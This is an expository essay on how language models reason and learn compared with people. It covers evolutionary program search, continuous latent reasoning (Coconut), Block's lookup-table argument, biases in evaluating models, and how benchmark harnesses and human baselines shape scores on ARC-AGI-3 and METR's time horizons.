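Independent attempts waste whatever was good about the failures. Evolutionary program search keeps the best attempts and builds on them:

1. Start with one or more programs that do the task, however badly.
2. Give a language model one of the better programs and its score, and ask for a change.
3. Run the changed program through an automatic test.
4. Keep it if it scores well, and return to step 2.

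Keeping only the highest-scoring candidates would soon fill the collection with near-copies of one idea. *Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a typical way to avoid this, in a search for programs that shorten prompts. The search spreads 42 starting programs over six separate "islands". Each island has 48 slots for programs of different complexity and degree of compression, and a new program competes only with the one in its slot. A mediocre program of an unusual kind can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one.

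DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, made this approach well known. One of its problems resembles the card game Set, in which players look for certain groups of three cards. The aim is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no such group. In the real game, cards have four properties, such as colour and shape, and the largest such collection has 20 cards. With eight properties, the maximum is unknown. The largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

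A run typically used about a million samples from the language model, and only four of 140 runs found the collection of 512. The search worked because a computer can check a collection quickly and with certainty.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, can change whole programs and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's weights unchanged, whereas a later system, TTT-Discover, trains them on the problem. The paper uses an AlphaEvolve-style search to look for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible without forming certain patterns.

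In most of these systems, the model proposes a change without testing anything first. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives each island a persistent agent that runs its own experiments before it submits a program. On two design tasks with three language models, this approach found better programs than the same system without experiments and than OpenEvolve, an open-source system inspired by AlphaEvolve. It reached the other systems' final quality with far fewer scored submissions but at a similar cost, presumably because the experiments use computation too.

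A programmer also changes a program, tests it and keeps what works, but usually follows one or two versions at a time. The closest human counterpart is a group of programmers, as in the contests that the software company MathWorks ran from the late 1990s. A computer scored every entry, and anyone could see the code. Contestants copied the leading entry, changed a few lines and resubmitted it, often many times a day. This procedure is nearly the same as evolutionary program search, except that people propose the changes.

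### Reasoning in activations instead of words

All these methods produce many texts. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which is meant to explore several possibilities within one run instead.

When an ordinary model reasons in words, the next input contains only the chosen token, not the rest of the information in the final layer's activations. Coconut skips the choice of token and feeds those activations, called a continuous thought, back as the next input. Training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with continuous thoughts one step at a time.

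Hao and colleagues tested this on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles with statements such as "every dax is a wug". The model has to follow a chain of statements to work out which of two categories something belongs to. In one puzzle, Alex belonged directly to four categories. After one continuous thought, the model's most probable next step was "lempus", at .33. After two, it was "rorpus", at .87, which comes under a different one of the four. Writing the word "lempus" would have committed the model to that category, but the first continuous thought evidently hadn't.

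Coconut solved 97.0% of these puzzles, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its reasoning. It did worse on school mathematics problems, solving 34.1% compared with 42.9%.

### How one vector can hold several paths

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can use continuous thoughts to search a graph, a set of points joined by arrows. The question is which of two points we can reach from a starting point. After c steps, the continuous thought is:

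t_c = (1 / √|V_c|) × Σ u_v

V_c is the set of points within c arrows of the start, |V_c| is its size, and u_v is the vector (list of numbers) that represents point v. The sum covers every point in V_c. Each u_v has length 1, and the dot product of the vectors for any two different points is 0, so the points can still be told apart in the sum.

Suppose the arrows are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and H→G. Can we get from A to F or to G?

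1. The search starts with A alone.
2. The first thought is (A + B + C) / √3.
3. The second is (A + B + C + D + E) / √5.
4. The third is (A + B + C + D + E + F) / √6.
5. Multiplying the third thought by F gives 1/√6, or about .41. Multiplying it by G gives 0, so the answer is F.

At each step, the current thought acts as a query that matches every arrow starting from a point already in it. The attention head copies the points where those arrows end into the thought, and the feed-forward layer then removes noise and makes the weights equal.

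This takes D steps, where D is the largest number of arrows needed to get from any point to another that it can reach. When a transformer with a fixed number of layers reasons in words, the best known method takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of points, though nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible. The vector records which points the search has reached but not the route to each.

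Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from random weights. It solved nearly all of a set of ProsQA puzzles, while a 12-layer model that wrote out its reasoning solved 83%. As in the proof, the two-layer model's thoughts were more similar to points the search had reached than to other points. But the proof gives all the reached points equal weight, while the trained model gave more weight to the ones it had just reached, possibly because of how it was trained.

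### Do trained models search this way?

In the original study, Hao and colleagues had already trained a control model through the same stages, but with a fixed "pause" token in place of the continuous thoughts. The token can't carry a result from one step to the next input. This model solved 96.6% of the ProsQA puzzles, almost as many as Coconut, so the gradual training seems to explain most of the improvement.

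In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found that the pause-token model also shows the pattern that had looked like a search of several branches. They then removed the thoughts from trained models. The table includes CODI, which learns continuous thoughts by imitating the activations of a model that reasons in words.

| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
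|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with training stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut depends on its thoughts for arithmetic but hardly at all for the graph puzzles, which were supposed to show parallel search. In arithmetic, Aswal and colleagues found little sign that a single thought holds several intermediate results. The thoughts can therefore be useful without holding several paths at once.

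Other studies also find that continuous thoughts can affect a model's answers. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set single thoughts to zero, which changed 10–20% of arithmetic answers or more in several models. The change often affected a later thought rather than the next one, whereas in written reasoning each step mostly affected the next. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) also argues that the thoughts contain meaningful steps, partly because adjusting them improved the models' reasoning.

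The best evidence for parallel search comes from models trained from scratch. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that such models gave substantial probability to several possible next points. Removing the thoughts cut a two-layer model's accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. That is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so the removal probably also disrupted how the model gives its answer. In models that had first learned to predict ordinary text, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, and those models seemed to find the answer directly from the question.

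Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that predicting text trains a model to settle on one token in its last layers. They gave Pythia-1B a blend of several tokens as a single input at different stages of its training, and the blend collapsed into a single prediction more strongly as training went on. A vector can hold several candidates, and small models can learn to use vectors this way, but there is little evidence that pre-trained language models do.

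### How much people can think about at once

People can also reason without words. Hao and colleagues cite brain scans in which the language regions stay largely inactive during many kinds of reasoning. It is harder to compare people with models on how many possibilities they can pursue at the same time.

Deliberate thought seems to be largely serial. In a common experiment, people press a key to classify a tone and then respond to a letter that appears a fraction of a second later. The sooner the letter follows the tone, the longer people take to respond to it. Pashler argued in 1994 that people can usually choose only one response at a time, so the second choice has to wait. But Eric Schumacher and colleagues reported in 2001 that, after enough practice, some people could do two simple tasks together with almost no delay.

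Much unconscious processing runs in parallel. David Swinney showed in 1979 that when people hear the word "bugs" in a story about insects, they briefly respond faster to words related to both insects and spying. A few syllables later, only the relevant meaning has this effect. Paul Cisek and John Kalaska found something similar in monkeys in 2005. While a monkey waited to learn which of two targets to reach for, neurons for both movements were active, and one group stopped firing once the monkey knew the target.

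So brains can hold several candidates at once and then drop most of them, much as a continuous thought is supposed to. But they may sometimes alternate between candidates instead. Kenneth Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that as rats approached a fork, cells representing the left and right paths could fire alternately, about eight times a second. A recording with coarser time resolution would have made the two look simultaneous.

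The human process closest to this graph search is spreading activation. In Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 theory, thinking of one concept partly activates the concepts linked to it, and then the concepts linked to those. Like Zhu and colleagues' search, this follows many links in parallel. But activation weakens with distance, while the transformer in the proof gives every point it reaches the same weight. The transformer also follows arrows in its current input rather than links learned over years. Someone who had just read 30 statements about daxes and wugs would probably have to trace them one at a time.

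A group could search the graph in parallel by sending someone down each branch, as a search party does in a cave. It would need more people at every fork, and they would have to report back before anyone knew the answer. The transformer keeps the whole search in a single fixed-size vector, and no person or group is known to do that with a graph they have just seen.

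## Whether a different mechanism counts against intelligence

A transformer that represents a whole search in one vector can reach the right answer by a method that no person or group is known to use. Philosophers disagree about whether the method matters in judging intelligence.

One view is that only behaviour counts, so any system that responds sensibly to whatever comes up is intelligent. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson call a general version of this view input-output functionalism. Functionalism in the usual sense, by contrast, defines a mental state by its causal role, so pain is roughly the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress and attempts to escape. Because a causal role includes effects on other mental states, some of what happens inside the system matters, though what the system is made of doesn't. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned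 Block explains that functionalists fault behaviourists for attributing minds to things that don't have them.

### Block's lookup table

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block points out that judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, for example, mostly looked for key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

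Block therefore considers a definition of intelligence that doesn't need a judge. On this definition, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then describes a machine that meets the definition:

1. Programmers list every typed conversation that could take place in an hour and keep those in which the machine's side is sensible.
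2. Someone types a remark, A. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B.
3. The person types another remark, C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth line.
4. The machine continues like this until the hour is over.

The machine only matches and copies text, so Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. If he is right, two systems could respond identically to everything and still differ in intelligence because they process information differently. Block calls this view psychologism.

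Psychologism doesn't require intelligent beings to think as people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose psychological mechanisms turn out to be very different from ours. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism.

The standard objection is that nobody could build the machine. If a judge makes 30 remarks, each chosen from only 1,000 possibilities, there are 10⁹⁰ possible series of remarks, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Stuart Shieber argued in 2014 that any physically possible machine of this kind would run out of stored replies too soon to pass a reasonable Turing test.

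*On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) discusses two other versions of the objection. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that Turing claimed only that passing the test shows thinking in the actual world, where the table can't exist. David Dowe and Alan Hájek would also require the program to be reasonably small, which would force it to compress its information about the world.

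The objection protects the Turing test as practical evidence of intelligence, but it doesn't protect the definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people usually direct Block's example against the claim that certain behaviour is logically sufficient for a mind, and for that purpose the machine only has to be conceivable. A size limit also concerns what is inside the machine, so anyone who adds one accepts that more than behaviour matters.

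McDermott instead questions whether the machine is unintelligent. If scientists had a program that modelled a human mind, software could in principle turn it into a table that gave the same replies, much as programmers store results in advance to save time. McDermott argues that we should then grant the table any mental states we would grant the program. This is hard to accept if the table only stores the results of finished calculations, because someone who copies answers from a mathematician's notes hasn't worked them out. But the argument does show that we can infer little from a simple lookup routine about how much thought or computation went into the table.

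### Mechanism as evidence

McDermott also notes that Block's machine depends on a time limit and on judges who don't compare transcripts. After an hour, it has no replies left. If it stores only one reply to each series of remarks, two judges who type the same remarks will get the same conversation. Anyone who knew the mechanism could predict these weaknesses, but an hour of good conversation wouldn't reveal them.

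This suggests a third view, that a system's mechanism matters because it is evidence of how the system will behave in new cases. A table of all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 does as well on those sums as someone who carries perfectly, but it has no answer to 136 + 59. Without its entry for 36 + 59, it couldn't answer that either, whereas someone who carries can work out a sum they haven't seen before.

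Treating mechanism as evidence doesn't fully answer Block. His table covers every possible hour-long conversation, so it can't fail on a new case during that hour, yet he would still call it unintelligent. The disagreement has little practical importance, since any system that people can build has to deal with cases it hasn't stored.

### Underrating models

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) describes two ways researchers underrate language models by judging them against people.

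One is auxiliary oversight, which means taking a failure as proof that a model lacks an ability when something incidental caused the failure. A draft of the article from 2025 describes three kinds of obstacle:

- *Extra demands.* Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two tests of grammar. Asking a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is better English often gave worse results than checking which sentence the model considered more probable.
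- *Too little computation.* An experimental model called Huginn can pass its activations through the same layers many times. One test sentence described someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few passes the model preferred "jars" as the missing words, but after more passes it preferred "glow sticks".
- *Interference.* A network may have learned a general procedure while another part of the network still pushes it towards a wrong answer. The memorised sums in Nanda and colleagues' small networks had this effect until later training removed them.

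Researchers could excuse any failure this way. Millière and Rathkopf limit the excuse to failures whose cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. The rule is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how the model works internally. With a closed model, researchers can only remove a suspected obstacle and see whether performance improves.

The other bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model's strategy can't be general if it differs from the human one. The 2025 draft contrasts a model that has memorised a table of sums with one that has learned a general but unfamiliar way to add. Only the second is competent at addition, because it can add numbers it hasn't seen together before.

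Millière and Rathkopf think that research has to begin with human abilities, but that these should guide the search without setting the conditions for success. Someone might instead make people the standard, because they are the only undisputed example of thinking in language. Millière and Rathkopf also warn against defining an ability partly by what a system is made of, since a silicon system would then fail whatever the evidence.

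Their remedy is to combine behavioural experiments with studies of what happens inside models, and to use the results of each to revise the other. For example, a test might suggest that a model can add, and a study of its components might show that it can add only short numbers. Researchers would then need to describe the ability more narrowly and design a new test. Repeating this could eventually produce a list of machine abilities that don't match the categories psychologists use for people.

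### Overrating models

The opposite error, anthropomorphism, is to attribute human abilities or processes to a model without enough evidence. It is at least as easy to make, because language models write fluently about their own thinking. Claude's mistaken claim to have carried the 1 is an example.

Training on human text doesn't make a model think like the people who wrote it. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* offers a thought experiment in which aliens train a transformer on their own internet. The transformer might think like the aliens, but it might also use much the same mechanisms as our models. Predicting a process well also doesn't require reproducing its steps. The post points out that people can predict what a Python program will print without translating it into machine code the way a computer does.

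A commenter replied with a long list of studies that found similarities between language models and brains. The post's author answered that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human cognition as a whole. Pinier and colleagues' experiment gives another reason for caution, since the attention heads that most resembled brain activity weren't the ones that contributed most to the model's answers.

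Researchers can also be too quick to see human procedures inside a model. Millière and Rathkopf warn that a feature or circuit that can be decoded may contribute little to what the model does. Someone who finds a "carry" feature, for instance, still has to show that changing it changes the model's answer.

Researchers can also go wrong in their choice of methods. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) identifies five assumptions that researchers carry over from people, including that models must reason in natural language and that developers should evaluate them on benchmarks originally meant for humans. Coconut is a counterexample to the first, because it can reason with continuous thoughts instead of words.

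Someone who underrates a model may fail to prepare for what it can do, while someone who overrates it may expect its abilities to come in the same combinations as a person's. For example, a person who can explain carrying in arithmetic can usually do it, so the explanation is a useful sign of the skill. When a model gives the same explanation, the skill needs to be checked separately.

### Shared mistakes in everyday reasoning

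The similarity between people and language models may sometimes be real. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared the two on short problems about everyday events. In one problem, soup is on a table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder.

The researchers tested 142 people and 46 models on a set of 433 problems, giving each person 55 of them. People answered 71% correctly on average. Small changes in wording could make a large difference. In a follow-up set, 79% of people gave the intended answer when there was coffee on the table, but less than 1% did when there was stew instead.

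Gemma-4-12B, the model whose answers best fitted people's, got only 61% right. Its results correlated at .89 with people's accuracy across the 22 combinations of topic and question format. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, better than people, but their answers were less similar to people's. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the human mistakes, because a second group tended to repeat them when they saw the same problem again.

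The researchers then looked for the attention heads behind the similarity:

1. For each problem, they wrote three variants that changed the relation that mattered, and therefore the answer. For example, "The painting is North of Ali" became "The painting is South of Ali".
2. They wrote three more that changed only details that shouldn't matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.
3. They estimated how much the model's answer would change if they patched in each head's output from each variant.
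4. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if the changes of relation had more effect, and content-sensitive if the changes of detail did.
5. They switched off increasing numbers of each kind and compared the model's answers with people's again.

Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly reduced the match with people. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off random heads did. The effect of content-sensitive heads also held in a combined analysis of 15 models.

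Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching. On this account, stew and a stove together suggest cooking, and that association overrides the detail that the stew is on the table. They don't claim that people or models lack abstract knowledge.

The evidence about models is causal, but the evidence about people comes only from their answers. Models learn from human text, so they could learn which answers people tend to give without producing them in the same way. The result of the switching-off test is also partly expected, because if irrelevant details affect how well people do, the heads that carry those details are the most likely source of a match. Some of the supposed mistakes may also be reasonable readings, since a person who reads about stew and a stove might assume that Ali is about to heat the stew. The researchers acknowledge that the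 problems are somewhat ambiguous.

"Pattern matching" can also describe many different procedures, so the study doesn't establish a shared mechanism at the level of detail used here for carrying. It does weaken the argument that models can't be reasoning because irrelevant details affect their answers. Lupyan found in 2013 that people who could state the rule for even numbers still sometimes mistook 798 for an odd number, and the same argument would imply that they weren't reasoning either.

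### A common form of learning

Rothschild sees a similarity between how people and machines learn. He starts from supervised learning, in which a system compares its output with a target and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. This may explain more of human learning than the scarcity of labelled examples in the world suggests, because developers have found ways to turn many other problems into supervised ones. They train language models to predict the next token, and they train image generators by adding known noise to a picture and having the network predict the noise. A game-playing program can use its own later estimates of a position as targets for earlier ones.

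Rothschild argues that this supports a modest form of associationism, the theory that people and animals learn by gradually adjusting links between things they experience. A well-known version is the rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972:

change in a link = learning rate × (actual outcome − total prediction)

Suppose a dog has learned that a bell fully predicts food, so the bell's link is 1. A light now comes on with the bell, and food follows. The outcome and the total prediction are both 1, so the light's link stays at 0. Leon Kamin had reported this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. If the total prediction were 0.6 and the learning rate 0.5, each link would rise by 0.2.

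Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a simple one-layer network by essentially the same rule as a well-supported theory of animal learning. The likeness is less certain in deeper networks, where backpropagation must calculate errors for units that have no target of their own.

Rothschild claims that if AI systems are useful models of human learning, one gradual, error-driven process may account for much more of that learning than critics thought. In 2002 Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why neural networks couldn't explain structured thinking. Current models make that position hard to defend. They show that this kind of learning is powerful, but they don't show that people use it.

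Even a close match in learning would not settle how the trained system works. Rothschild notes that associationist training can produce a system whose processing isn't associationist. He also grants that deep learning's success depends on network designs no associationist foresaw, and that deep networks still don't recover Newton's laws from observations of objects that obey them.

### Do representations converge?

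If all good learners end up representing the world in the same way, machines may become less foreign as they improve. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed something like this in 2024 and called it the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that pictures and text both come from the same world, so networks that predict either well should come to represent its structure in similar ways.

Huh and colleagues tested this by giving pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each picture and caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's activations and counted how many the two models shared. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about .16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. With about 1,000 items, chance would give .01. They acknowledged that they couldn't say whether .16 was a strong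 match with some noise or a weak match with large differences still to explain.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity partly for statistical reasons. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though there was still some overlap between models in which items were neighbours.

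Better performance also doesn't guarantee a particular internal organisation. In 2025 Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared two small networks that drew practically the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and the other was trained by gradient descent. Changing a single weight in the first network could open or close the skull's mouth, while such changes in the second tended to distort the whole picture.

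Systems with similar representations may still use different steps to compute with them. For example, language models from several families represent numbers with the same frequencies, but the Clock algorithm explains GPT-J's addition better than Llama's.

### Can a model add if it uses heuristics?

Suppose a model adds by combining many simple rules, as Nikankin and colleagues propose. We can construct an imaginary version that gets all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 right with 500 rules:

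1. Divide the numbers into 20 groups of five, such as 35–39 and 55–59. For each of the 400 pairs of groups, store the total of their middle numbers. For 36 + 59, this gives 37 + 57 = 94.
2. For each of the 100 pairs of last digits, store the last digit of their sum. For 6 and 9, this is 5.
3. Choose the number closest to 94 that ends in 5, which is 95.

The estimate is never wrong by more than 4, so the last digit always determines the right answer. These rules also work on new sums. The model could learn the last digit from 16 + 29 and the estimate from 37 + 55, then get 36 + 59 right the first time. This makes it more competent than a lookup table, even though no one is known to add this way.

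But the rules don't automatically extend to larger numbers. For numbers up to 999, the model would need about 40,000 rules for the estimates, while someone who carries can repeat the same procedure for another column.

The table lists evidence that would help to decide whether a real model can add:

| What to examine | Evidence of competence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| New sums | It gets sums right that were absent from its training data | It does well only on sums it has seen |
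| Errors | They follow from the procedure that explains its successes | They depend on how common the answer is in text |
| New contexts | It uses the same components in equations, prose and code | Rewording a sum makes it fail |
| Longer numbers | It can extend its method | Its accuracy collapses outside the training range |

Language models do fairly well on the first three. GPT-2-XL could add pairs of numbers it hadn't trained on. Most of GPT-J's errors were consistent with getting the last digit right but estimating the sum poorly. Claude used the same step for 6 + 9 in contexts other than ordinary sums. Llama 3 8B failed in some formats, but copying activations from a format where it succeeded usually corrected the errors, so these failures seem more like the result of an incidental obstacle than a missing ability.

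A model's failures on longer numbers are harder to judge. People also fail at long sums in their heads, but usually succeed with pencil and paper. A model with no rules for four-digit numbers would have a gap in competence, unless it could write out its working and apply its existing rules one column at a time.

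## What tests designed for humans measure in machines

A pupil who adds three-digit numbers correctly can usually add four-digit numbers too, but a model that relies on stored rules may not be able to. Many comparisons between people and models depend on inferring an untested ability from a test score.

### Why a person's score supports wider conclusions

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern across most tests of mental ability. If two abilities have a correlation of .5 across people, those who score two standard deviations above average on the first will, on average, score one standard deviation above average on the second.

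Psychologists also validate tests, for example by checking whether people with higher scores later get better grades. But all this evidence comes from people, who all have the same kind of brain.

The digit span test measures a limited working memory in people but copying in a transformer. A tester reads out a list of digits and the person repeats it. Most adults can repeat about seven, and people with a longer span tend to reason better. A language model can repeat thousands of digits by copying them from its context, so we can't infer from its span that it reasons hundreds of times better than a person.

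GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has an uneven profile for a different reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of practical computer tasks. The percentages aren't on the same scale, so the size of the gap means little. Still, very few people could solve even one of those mathematics problems, while millions use computers at work all day.

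David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that language models that did well on one of a dozen tests tended to do well on the rest, a pattern also found in people. This helps predict one model's scores from those of other models, but it doesn't justify applying correlations found in people to models.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that researchers should separate what a system can do from how it performs on a particular test. He recommended giving machines some of people's limits, giving people some of machines' limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In a 2019 experiment, he and Zhenglong Zhou showed people strange images that networks confidently labelled as ordinary objects. A network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the researchers had people choose between labels too, and people usually picked the network's label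 over a random one.

In earlier work, language models had done worse than people on sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. Andrew Lampinen pointed out in a 2024 study that the people had received instructions and training, while the models had to continue the sentences without either. When he put a few examples in the prompt, large models did better than the people had. His reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

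Comparing humans with models also requires matching their aids, such as calculators, and their time. Clock time is a poor measure for a model because it depends on the hardware, so researchers may instead limit its tokens or attempts.

Comparisons with humans also depend on which people set the standard. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people solved 100% of the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 test. This means that at least two people solved each puzzle, out of the two to ten who tried it. If ten people tried every puzzle and exactly two solved each one, the figure would still be 100%, but the average person would score 20%.

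### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the next test in that series, consists of small games on a coloured grid. Players get no instructions and have to work out both the rules and the goal. The score measures a model's efficiency by comparing the number of actions it takes with a human baseline.

A language model can't play such a game without a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls tools and manages what it carries from one step to the next.

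In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The record was 30.2%, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model had to work out the game again before each move from a log of its earlier moves and some brief notes.

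OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced old messages with a summary, a method called compaction. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, a more useful comparison than the statement that people can solve every game. Sol and the record holder played different games under different settings, so the 38.3% doesn't show that Sol had overtaken the other model.

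ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the newer model's results on two harnesses. On the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
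| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. With reasoning off, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so how the Adapter handles the rest of the conversation probably matters a lot.

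Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses 62.7%. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, told The Decoder (*OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*) that letting companies use different settings creates "a potential parity issue". He accepts different settings if the companies report them and the cost.

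Neither figure measures the model alone. The 99.9% is better evidence of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because the human testers also remembered what they had been thinking, and the Adapter seems to supply memory but no hints about the games. The 62.7% also depends on how well Astra chooses what to write down before it loses everything else, which the human testers never had to do. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to make that choice anyway.

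Aids can also favor the machine. On a third harness, Astra could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

On the Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI, and this result contradicts that. But an action count doesn't include the computation used to choose each action.

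It is less clear what success at these games implies about other work. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* claimed that the games make the same demands on agents as real-world tasks. After Astra's result, ARC Prize stressed that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world, and declined to call Astra a general intelligence. The earlier claim needs evidence that models with higher scores on the games also do better at real work, which is the kind of evidence psychologists collect for human tests.

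### How people and models learn the games

People and models with similar scores may not learn the games in the same way. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud as they played the public games. They collected 144 completed games from 64 people and compared them with model runs published by developers. The figures for models in the table come from mostly successful runs that used harnesses.

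| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed games in which the player described a rule only roughly | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Completed games with an analogy to something outside the game | 25.7% | 21.8% |
| Information-seeking spent exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Information-seeking spent testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Average actions from a rule first taking effect to the player recognising it | 90.8 | 24.4 |

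In one game, a person noticed that an enemy followed the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour without working out how long it lagged behind. In the same game, a model recorded a patrolling enemy's route as five row coordinates and a round trip of eight moves. People also seem more willing to try something just to see what happens. This difference may be smaller than it seems, because 35.5% of the models' information-seeking combined several purposes.

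The comparison is not a fair test. Liu and colleagues kept only games that people had completed, and they told people that detailed speech mattered more than speed. They had no control over how much computation the models used. Speech is also less precise than written notes, however well the speaker understands the game. The researchers recorded 593 mistaken conclusions about rules in 119 successful model runs and only 15 in the 144 human games, but they suggest that models may just state more of their beliefs.

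Astra's results show that such records can be a poor measure of ability. On the Standard harness, it completed 12 of the 25 games, and its records contain evidence that it recognised 77.5% of the rules it could have encountered. On the Adapter, it completed all 25, but the figure for recognised rules fell to 41.2%, presumably because much of its reasoning was hidden.

A good harness can also help older models. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 24 of the 25 public games with a harness called Schema, in runs published by Schema's makers.

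### Human time as a ruler

ARC-AGI-3 uses people's actions as its unit. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, uses people's time. In 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to models. For each model they fitted a curve that we can write as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

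The horizon makes it possible to compare models released years apart, because developers can keep adding longer tasks. But a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model works for two hours, or that it could do half of any job that takes a person two hours.

The main problem is that the time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty for people. Finding one changed digit in two copies of a long table might take a person all morning, but a transformer's attention mechanism is well suited to that kind of matching. When METR applied the method to other tests in July 2025, the best models' horizons varied between tests by a factor of more than 100. They were an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on tests of using a computer through its screen. A horizon therefore applies to a particular mix of tasks, and its growth is good evidence of progress on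 similar tasks but much weaker evidence of progress on others.

METR also based its human times on successful attempts. If most people fail a task and a few finish it quickly, the task counts as short.

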